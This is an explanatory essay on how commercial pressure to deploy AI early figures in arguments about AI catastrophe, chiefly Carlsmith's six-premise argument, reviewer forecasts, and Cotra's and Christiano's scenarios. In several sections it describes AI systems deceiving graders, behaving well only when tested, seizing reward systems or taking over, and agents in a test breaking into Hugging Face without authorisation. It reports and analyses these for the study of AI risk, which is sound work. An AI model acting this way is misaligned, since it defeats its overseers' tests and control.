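# Commercial pressure to deploy AI systems early, and its place in arguments about AI catastrophe

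## What does it mean to say that companies are under pressure to deploy AI early?

Deployment pressure is the net incentive for an AI company to put a new system to use now rather than test it further, repair it or wait. The companies that matter most are the few that train frontier models, which are models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. These companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a handful of others. Below, "developer" always means a company of this kind.

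Many arguments that AI could escape human control rest on the assumption that commercial pressure will lead developers to deploy powerful systems as soon as it is profitable, before they know whether the systems are safe. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021) included this assumption in a six-premise argument for catastrophe in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, and he also gave reasons to doubt it. Judging the assumption requires some knowledge of how a model gets from its first training run to the public, because a deployment is "early" only relative to the steps the developer could still have taken.

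### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the field by more than 100 independent experts, describes six stages of AI development, which overlap in practice. Developers begin by collecting and cleaning enormous amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its internal connections to reduce its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a "base model", which has broad knowledge but is not yet very useful as a product.

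Post-training then fits the model for particular kinds of work. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards outputs it wants and penalises those it does not. Developers usually alternate between this training and testing until the model meets their specifications. Engineers next build the model into a usable system by adding a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, and often software that lets the model browse the web or run code. A system that can plan and act over many steps with tools like these is an AI agent. The developer then deploys the system, and monitors and updates it for as long as it is in use.

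When a safety check comes at the end of this sequence, the model is otherwise ready to release, so each day the check takes is plainly a day of delay. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open-source models for which evaluation ran throughout the process, but the safety check came at the end, alongside the work of making the finished model efficient to run.

Deployment usually happens in steps. The developer's staff first use the model for real work such as writing code, which is internal deployment. The developer may then give access to selected customers, and later to anyone who signs up. Both of these later steps are release, meaning deployment to people outside the company. Not every model goes through every step. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) points out that a developer may keep a model for its own exclusive use either temporarily or permanently.

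A company can decide to wait at almost any of these points, as OpenAI's handling of its model Astra in the summer of 2026 shows. Agents in one of OpenAI's tests of hacking skill had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, early evidence suggested that Astra, then still in development, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's safety framework, its published policy on which safeguards a model needs. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company responded first during training, pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy and keeping its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also restricted its own use of Astra. From 7 August, it required extra monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools, and many research jobs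 stayed paused until engineers had moved them to more secure environments.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against misuse and against unauthorised actions by the model. When OpenAI announced the release, it limited the most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers and planned to give wider access later to people defending computer systems.

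Developers usually have more options than launching or not launching. They can hold back a training run, some internal jobs, a single function or a class of customers, and each option has its own drawbacks. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" without giving a figure, though it did estimate that the new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. These are OpenAI's statements about itself, and it had some reason to make its caution look expensive.

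When a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone can download and keep them. Nobody can recall them afterwards, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes, so any waiting has to happen before release.

### Deployment, early deployment and power-seeking

Carlsmith treats deployment as the point where a system moves from development and testing into a position of real influence, even if it exerts that influence through people who follow its instructions. Similarly, a trainee bus driver who has only driven round the depot is still in testing, and the company deploys her when she first carries passengers. This would be true even if the only passengers were the company's own mechanics, and internal use of an AI system likewise counts as deployment.

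Early deployment means releasing a system at or near the point where doing so first becomes profitable for the developer, before the checks that would be worthwhile for society as a whole. A landlord does something similar by letting a flat as soon as the paint dries, without having the boiler inspected. He collects rent sooner, but a gas leak would also harm the family upstairs, who had no say. Whether a deployment is early in this sense depends little on how long the system took to develop. A model released after two years of work can be early if one more cheap test would have caught a serious problem.

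Misaligned power-seeking occurs when an AI system gains or keeps influence in ways its designers did not intend, because of problems with its objectives. A bookkeeper hired to pay the bills does something similar if he quietly makes himself the only person able to sign for the company's account, so that the owners can no longer risk dismissing him. His competence is part of the problem. Carlsmith similarly contrasts a worker who botches a presentation with one who steals from the firm, and likens misaligned behaviour to the theft because the system is competent at something its designers never wanted.

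Much misaligned behaviour does not involve seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI system that runs an electricity grid and is supposed to supply two towns, but because its objectives are faulty, it supplies only one of them during certain storms. This could do a lot of harm, but the engineers can take back control of the grid. The case is different if the system breaks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists the engineers when they try to remove it. Carlsmith focuses on such power-seeking behaviour because a system that does not seek power can do only as much harm as its existing position allows, and will not resist losing that position.

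### Why it matters whether anyone uses the system

A system that is hard to make safe harms few people, if any, when nobody uses it. Carlsmith argues that if engineers could not build planes that reliably stayed in the air, people would stop flying after some initial accidents, so there would not be constant crashes. Similarly, he says we should expect firms to have trouble making a profitable house-cleaning robot, rather than expect such robots to kill many cats, if developers cannot give them the right objectives.

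Technical difficulty alone is therefore not enough to support the argument that AI will lead to catastrophe. The argument also needs a reason why people would use the system anyway, and pressure to deploy is the obvious candidate.

The comparison with planes suits some products better than others, though. A plane crash is public, follows soon after the mistake, and kills people who chose to board. An AI system with faulty objectives might do excellent work throughout testing and for some time afterwards. Carlsmith worries about systems like this, which look attractive to deploy and would seek power only in circumstances the tests did not cover. The argument that people would not fly in unsafe planes is much less reassuring if customers cannot tell that a system is unsafe.

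Testing can also do harm. The Hugging Face break-in happened during an evaluation, not while a customer was using the system. Carlsmith calls it "unintentional deployment" when a system gets out of its test environment and gains influence that nobody meant to give it. Commercial pressure has less to do with such cases, except where it rushes the people who build the test environment.

### Three claims that people run together

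Someone who says that companies are under pressure to deploy early could mean any of the following:

- (a) Capable AI agents are worth a great deal, so someone will build them.
- (b) Each week of waiting costs the developer money or position.
- (c) That cost is large enough to outweigh danger that the developer knows of or could find out.

The case for (a) is fairly strong. Carlsmith observes that many things people want done, such as running a scientific experiment or creating and selling a product, seem to require a system that makes plans and adapts them to how the world works. Leaving all such work to humans would sharply limit what AI could be used for. But this is a reason to build agents at some point, not necessarily to release them early, because a product already worth billions can be worth more if its flaws are fixed first.

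The standard reason for (b), given in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, is that developers who delay a release for extra testing risk losing market share to less cautious competitors. This explains the direction of the pressure but not its strength, and (c) is entirely about its strength.

In this invented example, the product is valuable and delay is costly, but (c) fails. A developer has a coding agent ready to sell, and customers would pay hundreds of millions of dollars a year for it. Each week of delay permanently loses the developer $10 million in profit to rivals. Its engineers think there is a 5% chance that the agent has a fault that would wipe customers' databases. Four weeks of work would find and fix any such fault. If the fault reached customers, refunds, lawsuits and lost contracts would cost the developer $2 billion.

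Waiting costs 4 × $10 million, or $40 million. Releasing at once carries an expected loss of 0.05 × $2 billion, or $100 million. The developer therefore waits, even if it cares only about money.

Now suppose the customers' contracts limit what they can recover, so the developer would bear only $500 million of the $2 billion and the customers would bear the rest. The developer's own expected loss falls to $25 million. Waiting still costs it $40 million, so it releases, although the total expected damage is still $100 million. Here (c) is true. The value of the agent and the weekly cost of delay are the same in both versions, and only who pays for the accident has changed. Economists use the term "externality" for a cost that falls on people other than the one who makes the decision.

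The words "or could find out" in (c) cover a developer that could have found a fault but didn't check. In the example, nobody knows that the agent has a fault, but the engineers suspect one and have a test that would settle the question. A developer that skips such a test to save four weeks gives in to the pressure to release early just as much as one that ignores a bad result. If no available test would have found the fault, the release was an honest mistake, and pressure does not explain it. Real cases will often be hard to classify. Carlsmith separates what decision-makers believe about a system from the costs and benefits they weigh, but he also lists the effort they put into gathering evidence among the things that shape their beliefs. A developer in a hurry may therefore check too little and end up sincerely confident.

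People who accept that delay is costly still disagree about (c). *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected the judgements of 272 experts. One comment was that market forces will push firms to release models even when they understand internally that outsized harms are probable. Another was that developers will want to avoid "an AI Three Mile Island", after the American nuclear accident of 1979, because of the backlash from the public and regulators. These are individual remarks, not the panel's verdict, but they show the two sides of the dispute. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes a middle position. It argues that competition can encourage earlier deployment and less evaluation but does not always reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the benefits of reliable systems can change the outcome. On that view, anyone who asserts (c) has to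 show that it holds in the setting in question.

### Commercial motives and the others

Profit is only one incentive to deploy AI. Carlsmith also lists power for oneself or one's country, solving social problems, prestige, the thrill of scientific progress, keeping up with a competitor, and stopping someone else from deploying first.

The commercial motives are profit, market position and investor confidence. Investors may matter a good deal at the moment. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some work while Anthropic insisted it had no need to slow down. This difference could put the two companies on separate release schedules just as both prepared for expected stock-market listings.

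National rivalry puts pressure on governments as well as companies. A state that considers AI strategically important may hesitate to impose safety measures that slow its own developers if it thinks other states will not do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this trade-off separately from competition between companies. Being first also brings prestige, whether or not the product makes money. The wish to do good can create just as much pressure, since someone who believes that a model will help cure a disease has a reason to resent each month of testing, even if they work for a charity.

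In practice the motives mix, and outsiders can seldom tell them apart. OpenAI describes helping defenders find and fix security flaws as a central pillar of its approach to safety. That is a public-spirited reason to release Astra, but Astra is also a product. Distinguishing the motives is still useful because they call for different remedies. A larger fine or a stricter court changes a calculation about profit, as the coding agent shows, but would probably have little effect on a government that fears falling behind a rival. What follows focuses on the commercial motives and discusses the others where they add to the pressure to deploy early.

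## How does Carlsmith's argument use deployment pressure?

Carlsmith wrote his report in April 2021 for Open Philanthropy, the grant-making foundation where he worked. The report breaks the case for expecting an AI catastrophe into six premises about what will happen by 2070. Several of them involve developers' motives, but he argues separately, and for different reasons, that developers will have an incentive to build capable systems and that they will have an incentive to deploy dangerous ones.

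### The six premises

The premises concern what he calls APS systems (short for advanced, planning and strategically aware). Such a system beats the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, hacking or military strategy. It makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and it has a reasonably accurate picture of what power over people and the world would bring it. The argument is that by 2070:

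1. It will become possible and financially feasible to build APS systems (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways once deployed than to build ones that would, but that are still at least superficially attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed APS systems will seek power in unintended ways and do enormous damage, say more than $1 trillion in total (65%).
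5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation (95%).

Each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, so multiplying them gives the probability that all six are true: 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051, or about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that do not quite fit the premises. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. He published only the new total, so readers can't tell whether he had changed his mind about incentives, alignment or something else.

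Carlsmith asks readers to treat all these numbers as tentative. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending partly on his mood.

The wording of premise 2 changes within the report. In the introduction, it covers incentives to "build and deploy" APS systems, but in the abstract and the closing section, where Carlsmith gives it a probability of 80%, it covers only incentives to build them. The narrower version fits his reasons better, since they are all about why such systems would be useful or hard to avoid.

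Short statements of the argument can leave the deployment step almost entirely implicit. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, David Thorstad (2026) restates the premises from a book chapter that Carlsmith published in 2025. Premise 4 in that version is only that some misaligned systems will seek power over humans in high-impact ways. Someone still has to put those systems to use, and in the 2021 report Carlsmith argues at length that someone will.

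### The incentive to build

Carlsmith gives usefulness the most weight of his three reasons for premise 2. This is the argument behind claim (a), that capable agents are worth building, and he applies it to both planning and a broad understanding of the world.

The available techniques may also lead developers to build systems that plan. Developers lack training data for many jobs, so the cheapest way to automate them may be to train one general system that can plan and knows how the world works, and then adapt it to each job. Planning could also arise as a by-product. A system trained only to predict text might begin to plan internally once it became sophisticated enough, and its designers might be unable to tell.

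Carlsmith uses "incentive" in an unusually broad sense to cover all three reasons. If people will pay well for tables, and the cheapest way to make them is from flammable wood, he would say there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if every customer would prefer one that does not burn. Similarly, there can be an incentive to build systems that understand power even if no customer wants that feature.

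Premise 2 supports claim (a), but it has no bearing on how long anyone will wait before deploying a system. Similarly, a carpenter with a good reason to buy flammable wood can still treat it with fire retardant before selling anything made from it.

Carlsmith gives premise 2 a 20% chance of being false, mostly because companies may not need APS systems. They might automate a chief executive's job with several specialised programs, one proposing plans, another predicting their effect on earnings, and a third predicting whether a panel of human judges would find them legal and ethical. He notes that the programs might together amount to an APS system anyway. But he is also wary of his own intuition that a task "obviously" requires planning, because people have often been wrong about what AI would need in order to do what humans do. The agents that developers now build and test, such as those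 that broke into Hugging Face, suggest that the industry has not stuck to narrow tools, though many are still in use.

### Why would anyone deploy a misaligned system?

Carlsmith discusses deployment in the fifth section of his report, beginning with reasons to expect caution. Besides the examples of planes and cleaning robots described earlier, he points out that an unsafe product can bring lawsuits, regulation and a ruined reputation. A bad enough failure could also hurt the people who chose to release the product, or their families. For example, everyone involved in creating a doomsday virus has a strong incentive to keep it in the laboratory.

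Carlsmith then asks the reader to suppose that a system is misaligned and would seek power if deployed. The people in charge can deploy it, test it more, retrain it or scrap it. Their choice depends on how likely they think misalignment is, and on what they expect to gain or lose in each case.

Their beliefs depend on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tests are, how well they can foresee the situations the system will face, and whether they have seen similar problems before. The system may also have deceived them. They consider the losses just listed, along with harm to other people to the extent they care about it.

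A misaligned system can still bring benefits. It might earn money for years before it causes trouble, and the developer might expect the trouble to be small or easy to contain. So a developer might deploy a system even if it was sure the system was misaligned.

Carlsmith presents the model only as a diagram and calls it a toy model, but it can be written as a formula. Let p be the developer's probability that the system is misaligned, G its gain from deploying a safe system, L its net loss from deploying a misaligned one, and W the value of waiting. The developer deploys when (1 − p) × G − p × L is greater than W.

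Suppose, with invented figures, that G is $100 million, L is $1,000 million and W is $40 million. A developer that puts p at 3% values deployment at $97 million − $30 million = $67 million, which is more than W, so it deploys. At 10%, deployment is worth −$10 million, which is less than W, so it waits. Deploying and waiting are worth the same when p is about 5.5%.

If a failure would cost society as a whole $10 billion, with the other figures unchanged, deployment is worthwhile for society only if p is below about 0.6%. A developer that puts the risk at 3% will therefore deploy when everyone else would want it to wait, while believing that the system is almost certainly safe. Claim (c), that the cost of waiting outweighs known danger, can thus be true of people who never think they are taking a serious risk.

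Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher who reviewed a draft of the report, objected that the discussion of deployment relied too much on rational cost-benefit analysis and too little on biases. The objection is reasonable because p in the formula is whatever the developer believes, and people who have spent two years on a model, and whose bonuses depend on its launch, may arrive at a low p without much evidence.

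### What tips the decision

Carlsmith identifies four factors that make a bad decision more likely: externalities and competition (which he treats as one factor), the number of actors, the need for a system to be useful, and deception.

The gap between 5.5% and 0.6% in the example is an externality. Carlsmith compares it with carbon emissions, where the emitter bears only a tiny part of the harm. One deployment may also add so little risk that the developer can dismiss its share as negligible, while the risks build up over many systems and years. He admits that the comparison is imperfect, because an AI catastrophe could harm the decision-makers themselves, perhaps quickly. But people have knowingly risked death for power, glory, national victory and scientific discovery, so he does not think fear of death would stop everyone.

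Competition adds to the problem because effort spent on safety slows work on capabilities. A developer that would be careful if its lead were secure may take more risk to keep that lead, and its rivals may do the same in response. Carlsmith treats the strength of this effect in AI as an empirical question, since drug makers also compete to be first, without an obvious collapse in safety.

The number of developers matters even if most of them are careful. Suppose that each developer able to build a dangerous system has a 5% chance of deploying it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one deploys is then about 23% with five developers and about 64% with twenty. The developers who deploy will also tend to be those who most underestimate the danger. Carlsmith likens this to the "winner's curse", the tendency of the winning bidder at an auction to have overvalued the prize.

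The number of actors able to build an APS system is probably the factor that depends most on the state of the industry. One anonymous reviewer, a software engineer on an AI research team, objected that the climate comparison is misleading because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build such a system. Only a handful of developers are at the frontier, so a low estimate is more accurate for now. But Carlsmith expects the number to grow unless someone actively prevents it.

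Developers have no commercial reason to deploy a system that fails openly, since nobody profits from an assistant that ignores instructions. But they will find it hard to hold back a system that performs superbly in tests, even though good test results do not prove that it will behave well in situations the tests left out.

Deception would widen this gap. A system with long-term objectives might achieve them better if people deployed it, which would give it a reason to behave well during tests, whatever it might do later. Carlsmith mentions a crude precedent in simulated evolution. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast his digital organisms replicated, so he measured each mutant's rate in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The organisms evolved to stop replicating during the test. When he randomised the test so that they could not easily detect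 it, they evolved to replicate faster only some of the time, and some of them passed the test.

Selection alone can produce behaviour that defeats a test, as it did in Ofria's experiment, where nothing understood anything. This doesn't settle whether advanced AI systems will often defeat tests deliberately. Carlsmith calls deception "a fairly specific behavior", because a system must care about what happens after deployment, expect to gain from the deception, and avoid detection by people who are looking for it.

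### The engineered chimpanzees

Carlsmith illustrates how hard it would be to leave a useful system alone by imagining that scientists create chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans. At first the chimpanzees stay in a laboratory and do low-stakes intellectual tasks in return for food and entertainment. They could clearly design vaccines, cure cancers and devise winning strategies for businesses and armies, and they would do so for the right rewards. But they have no wish to help people for its own sake, and in some circumstances they would seize power to get more of what they want.

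Carlsmith thinks people would find it harder and harder to avoid using the chimpanzees. If a new pandemic broke out, people would feel strong pressure to ask them for a vaccine. Politicians who refused their help would lose elections to those who accepted it, and companies and armies that refused it would fall behind their rivals. As people relied on the chimpanzees for more, the chimpanzees would get more opportunities to take power.

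The story supports claim (a), that capable agents are worth having, and its pandemic supports claim (b), that waiting causes losses, at least in an emergency. Carlsmith evidently means the story to support claim (c) too, since everyone in it can know that the chimpanzees are dangerous, but its support for (c) is weaker. He describes the benefits vividly but does not estimate what a laboratory would lose by keeping the chimpanzees confined for another six months, or what it would owe if they escaped.

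Even in the pandemic, doctors could put the chimpanzees' vaccine through ordinary trials while the animals stayed in the laboratory. This would still be deployment on Carlsmith's definition, because people would be acting on the animals' advice, but it would not be early, because doctors would have tested the vaccine.

Carlsmith concludes only that the temptation may be too great for some of those involved. The analogy supports claim (c) only if we also assume that many independent actors will have such systems. If one laboratory has all the chimpanzees, the outcome depends on that laboratory's judgement, but if fifty laboratories have them, it depends on the least cautious of the fifty.

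The story works better as a picture of gradual change. Each user gives the dangerous animals one more job, which looks worthwhile on its own, and nobody decides to let the animals run the world.

### Systems that look good enough

In Carlsmith's argument, commercial pressure is dangerous because systems that will seek power later can look worth deploying now, and are much easier to build than safe ones. The pressure would do limited harm if either condition failed. Even a greedy developer could not sell many systems that misbehaved openly in testing, and if safe systems were just as easy to build, the developer could sell those instead. This is why so much of the argument depends on the phrase "superficially attractive to deploy" in premise 3.

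Carlsmith mentions two reasons a dangerous system can be attractive to deploy when he explains his 40% estimate. The developer may mistakenly believe the system is safe, because it is impressive and the tests have found nothing wrong. Or the developer may know or suspect that something is wrong and want to deploy it anyway, because the profits are large and other people would bear most of the harm.

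The difference matters because claim (c) does not cover honest mistakes. Carlsmith does not split his 40% between the two cases, so readers cannot tell from his figures how much the argument relies on anyone knowingly taking the risk.

Katja Grace, who researches AI risk, questioned Carlsmith about the second case. His definition of misaligned behaviour requires the behaviour to be "unintended", and it is unclear whether power-seeking meets that requirement if the designer thought it quite likely and deployed the system anyway. Carlsmith decided to count such cases as unintended but admitted that the choice "isn't particularly principled". Someone who counted them as human misuse of AI would have to remove them from the argument, which would then depend more on cases where designers deploy a dangerous system by mistake.

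Incentives also affect premise 3 directly. In an appendix, Carlsmith gives a shorter version of the argument that leaves out premise 2. He lowers the probability of premise 3 from 40% to 35% in this version because, without strong incentives to build APS systems, fewer dangerous ones would seem attractive to deploy. Taken literally, the two figures imply a probability of about 15% in a world without those incentives, since 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 15% = 35%. Both figures are too rough to make the 15% reliable, but he evidently thinks incentives make a considerable difference.

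Carlsmith puts premise 3 at only 40% partly because of the same commercial and legal forces. He expects the threat of regulation, liability and personal harm to make uncertain systems less attractive, and ordinary testing to reveal many problems in time. He also thinks developers could plausibly remove much of the tendency to seek power just by penalising it strongly in training.

### How much depends on the pressure?

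Premise 4 requires that these systems, besides looking attractive, be put into use and do great harm. Carlsmith gives it 65% because he is pessimistic about international coordination and expects less responsible actors to start using risky systems, which would put pressure on the rest to follow. The other 35% accounts for earlier failures that prompt a proper response, systems too limited to do so much damage, and everyone's strong motive to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake.

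Changing one probability at a time shows roughly how much each premise affects the total. If premise 2 is 40% instead of 80%, the total falls from 5.1% to 2.6%. If it is certain, the total rises only to 6.4%. Arguing that AI agents will be profitable therefore can't make Carlsmith's estimate very high, because he already considers that likely. Premise 4 leaves more room for an increase. Setting it to 100% raises the total to 7.9%, while setting it to 20% lowers the total to 1.6%.

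These calculations hold everything else fixed, which is a little artificial. Someone who doubts claim (c) should probably lower premises 3 and 4 together, because fewer dangerous systems would be attractive to deploy and fewer of those would go into use. If they accept 80% for premise 2 but put premise 3 at 25% and premise 4 at 20%, the total is about 1%. Someone who believes the pressure is strong might accept the same 80% but put premise 3 at 60% and premise 4 at 90%, for a total of about 10.7%. Their totals differ roughly tenfold even though they agree that APS systems are worth building.

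### What reviewers and forecasters made of it

Open Philanthropy asked people to review the draft and has published twelve of the reviews. In its *Alignment report reviewer questions*, it asked for rough probabilities because it considered even these more useful than words such as "plausible". Eleven of the twelve gave a figure for incentives. Their answers ranged from 20% to 90%, with a median of 80%, the same as Carlsmith's figure.

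The foundation also paid for a separate assessment by superforecasters, people with unusually good records of predicting events. The company Good Judgment brought them together. The table compares their combined forecast from May 2023 with the original figures and with three of the individual reviews, by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel and Thorstad.

| Premise | 2021 report | Superforecasters | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel | Thorstad |
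|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 77% | 30% | 75% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% | 20% |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 58% | 75% | 15% | 0.1% |
| 4. Power-seeking does great damage | 65% | 25% | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 30% | 0.5% |
| 6. The loss is a catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 98% | 75% | 98% |
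| Overall | about 5% | 1% | 65% | 0.4% | 0.00002% |

The overall figures are people's own judgements and need not equal the product of the rows. Garfinkel and Kokotajlo are close on incentives, but their overall figures differ more than a hundredfold. Leopold Aschenbrenner, another reviewer, agreed exactly with Carlsmith on premises 2, 3 and 4, but his overall figure was only 0.5%. He expected APS systems to arrive later, thought misbehaving systems would be easier to correct, and was less sure that losing control would be a catastrophe.

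The superforecasters were more confident than Carlsmith that companies would have reasons to build APS systems and that safe ones would be harder to build. They were less confident in premise 4, which they put at 25%. They may expect companies or governments to hold dangerous systems back, or they may just as easily expect deployed systems to do less damage. Using their 25% in Carlsmith's calculation lowers the total to about 2%. Using their 5% for premise 5 instead lowers it to about 0.6%, so they disagreed with him most about what happens after deployment has gone wrong.

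Some reviewers thought the six premises left out ways that a dangerous system could come into use. The forecaster Eli Lifland pointed to systems that get deployed even though they are not superficially attractive, and thought the report gave too little weight to the problem of many actors. The philosopher Ben Levinstein wanted more attention to the possibility that humans would voluntarily hand power to AI systems. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, put the overall risk above 77%. He expected society to respond so incompetently that things could go wrong even if alignment were not especially difficult. On his view, the world might not be much safer even if claim (c) were false of most developers.

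Carlsmith told the superforecasters in 2023 that he had become somewhat more sceptical of his own view but had not moved far towards theirs, mainly because the arguments in their reviews had not persuaded him. His 2025 chapter keeps the same six steps. He joined Anthropic that year, so he now works for one of the companies whose decisions the argument is about.

### Would the deployed systems want that much power?

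Thorstad gave incentives 20%, the lowest figure from any reviewer, but his main reason for doubt was premise 3, which he gave 0.1%. Replacing only Carlsmith's figure for incentives with Thorstad's would reduce Carlsmith's total to about 1.3%, while replacing only the figure for premise 3 would reduce it to about 0.013%.

Thorstad's 2026 paper has the same emphasis. He discusses how critics might attack the premises on feasibility, disempowerment and catastrophe, then attacks premises 3 and 4 himself. He argues against the idea that agents with many different goals will seek power because power helps with almost any goal, but he does not dispute the incentives. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law.

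The argument for catastrophe therefore requires systems that care so little about people that they would accept humanity's permanent loss of power to achieve their goals. Misalignment is often much milder. A company might well deploy a misaligned system that valued green tea slightly too highly, for example, without endangering the species. Thorstad accepts that training can give systems faulty goals that escape detection. Designers rewarded one robot for the height of a brick's top when the robot released it, and the robot learned to stand the brick upright and let it fall instead of stacking it. But he thinks that such examples fall far short of the misalignment required, and that many involve very simple systems.

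If he is right, commercial pressure could put many faulty systems into use, and the result would be ordinary harm such as bad products, losses and accidents. Critics could then reject the argument for catastrophe without showing that companies are cautious.

Part of Carlsmith's evidence is weak, however, because a model's answer to a question is limited evidence about what an agent will do when it has tools and a task to complete. He asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. In July 2026, a month after the date of his paper, agents that broke into Hugging Face took actions that OpenAI had not authorised. They did not try to take over the world, so the episode does not refute his main point, but it shows that good answers in conversation are a poor reason for a developer to skip a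 test.

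## Which other accounts of AI catastrophe depend on early deployment, and which do not?

Carlsmith's argument depends on someone putting a dangerous system to use. So do most other well-known accounts of AI catastrophe, but they differ on who does this and why. They also differ on how much it would help if developers were patient, meaning that they held a system back for as long as more testing or repair was worthwhile for society.

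### Cotra's company passes its own tests

In *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022), Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, imagines a company called Magma that trains a model, Alex, to do any research a scientist could do at a computer. Alex learns first by predicting text and video, then by imitating people, and finally by reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with people grading much of its work. Once Alex meets Magma's safety and ethics standards, the company connects hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to the internet and has them work on whatever helps its profits, such as better chips, robots and AI software.

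Cotra argues that an AI takeover is more likely than not if this kind of training keeps working as models grow, and if companies behave in two ways:

- Racing forward: they try to train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before the models could defeat all of humanity.
- Naive safety effort: they work hard on everyday safety, but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

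She makes these assumptions about companies to explore what would happen without special precautions, not because she believes them. She also deliberately leaves aside how people would respond to warning signs. Her conclusion is therefore not evidence that a real company would behave like Magma.

Alex passes Magma's tests because it understands how people grade it. Graders make mistakes, and when Alex knows better than they do, it earns more reward by telling them what they already believe. The best strategy in training is to behave well whenever a grader might notice and cheat when nobody will notice. If Magma penalises the bad behaviour it catches, Alex learns to avoid whatever graders can catch. These corrections stop Alex from making prejudiced remarks, deleting codebases and doing other things that would put off customers, so Magma can sell it.

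After deployment, the copies do research that makes further copies cheaper and more capable. Magma's staff soon understand as little of events as someone from 1700 watching a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They can reward Alex only for crude results such as rising profits. At some point, Alex can get more reward by seizing control of the reward system than by doing the work it is rewarded for, and Cotra thinks it would probably try to take over even if it had come to want something other than reward.

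Magma believes it is acting responsibly, because it has fixed every problem that would make the product unsellable. It does not knowingly accept a grave danger for money. Claim (c) says that the cost of waiting outweighs danger the developer knows of or could find out about. Whether this is true of Magma depends on whether a better test was available. Cotra mentions research on inspecting a model's internal computation and on helping human supervisors keep up with more capable systems, but when she wrote, nobody had yet used these methods to train a leading model.

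If Magma waited six months and ran the same tests again, Alex would pass again, so delay alone would not prevent a takeover. Delay would help if Magma used the time to develop different tests, or if it then deployed few enough copies for its staff to follow their work. Cotra says she is not claiming that takeover is inherently very hard to avoid, so her account does depend on haste, or on a developer that does not know what to do with extra time. She also expects real development to be more gradual than in her story, with no clear line between deploying one model and training the next, so there might be no single point at which a developer could choose to wait.

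Her own reason for doubting that companies will pause is that, if enormously powerful systems are possible, she expects someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, to race to build them, and everyone else to feel some pressure to get there first. This reason has little to do with lost sales.

In *Success without dignity* (2023), her colleague Holden Karnofsky took up the questions she had set aside. He calls danger from this kind of training "likely by default - but not assured", partly because developers have other reasons to invest in accurate grading. A model that fools its graders is often a worse product too. Developers now say they will redirect AI labour to safety research as the risks grow, but none has committed to a particular share, as Robert Wiblin points out in introducing a 2025 interview with Cotra. A developer in a hurry could therefore decide later to redirect very little.

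### Christiano's gradual handover

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes a catastrophe that does not result from any single launch. In this scenario, companies, investors, police forces and legislators hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems get results. But trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure, such as reducing reported crime, which is not quite the same as reducing crime. A police system rewarded for fewer complaints can succeed by discouraging people from complaining.

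At first, people notice such problems and choose better measures. As the systems grow more complicated, people can no longer do this without help, so they rely on other machines to correct them, and those machines pursue measurable goals of their own. People do get richer for a while, so there may be no moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

In the second half of the essay, some systems come to seek influence for themselves. They do well in training because that helps them gain influence, and they have a reason to seem honest if the developer favours systems that seem honest. They stay useful until a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, leads many of them to fail at once in a world that can't run without them.

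The pressure falls mainly on the people who use AI. Christiano expects that some governments may try to slow down but will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Delegating work to AI also gets harder to reverse over time. In a 2021 interview with AXRP, an AI safety podcast, he compares the systems to 100 billion employees. Once people have delegated that much work, he says, they have no other options, and nearly everyone "doing anything in the world", by then mostly AI systems, would oppose going back.

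A delay by one developer would make little difference here, because its customers would be just as eager to delegate when the product arrived. A delay across the whole industry might do more. Christiano thinks the problems are worse when progress is fast, but says he would be scared even with several years to prepare. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, he says people have a better chance of understanding AI systems if there are fewer of them and more human labour goes into each deployment. He adds that removing almost every aggravating factor he lists would still leave some risk. Commercial pressure makes the catastrophe he describes more likely, but the underlying problem is that nobody knows how to train systems to pursue what people actually want.

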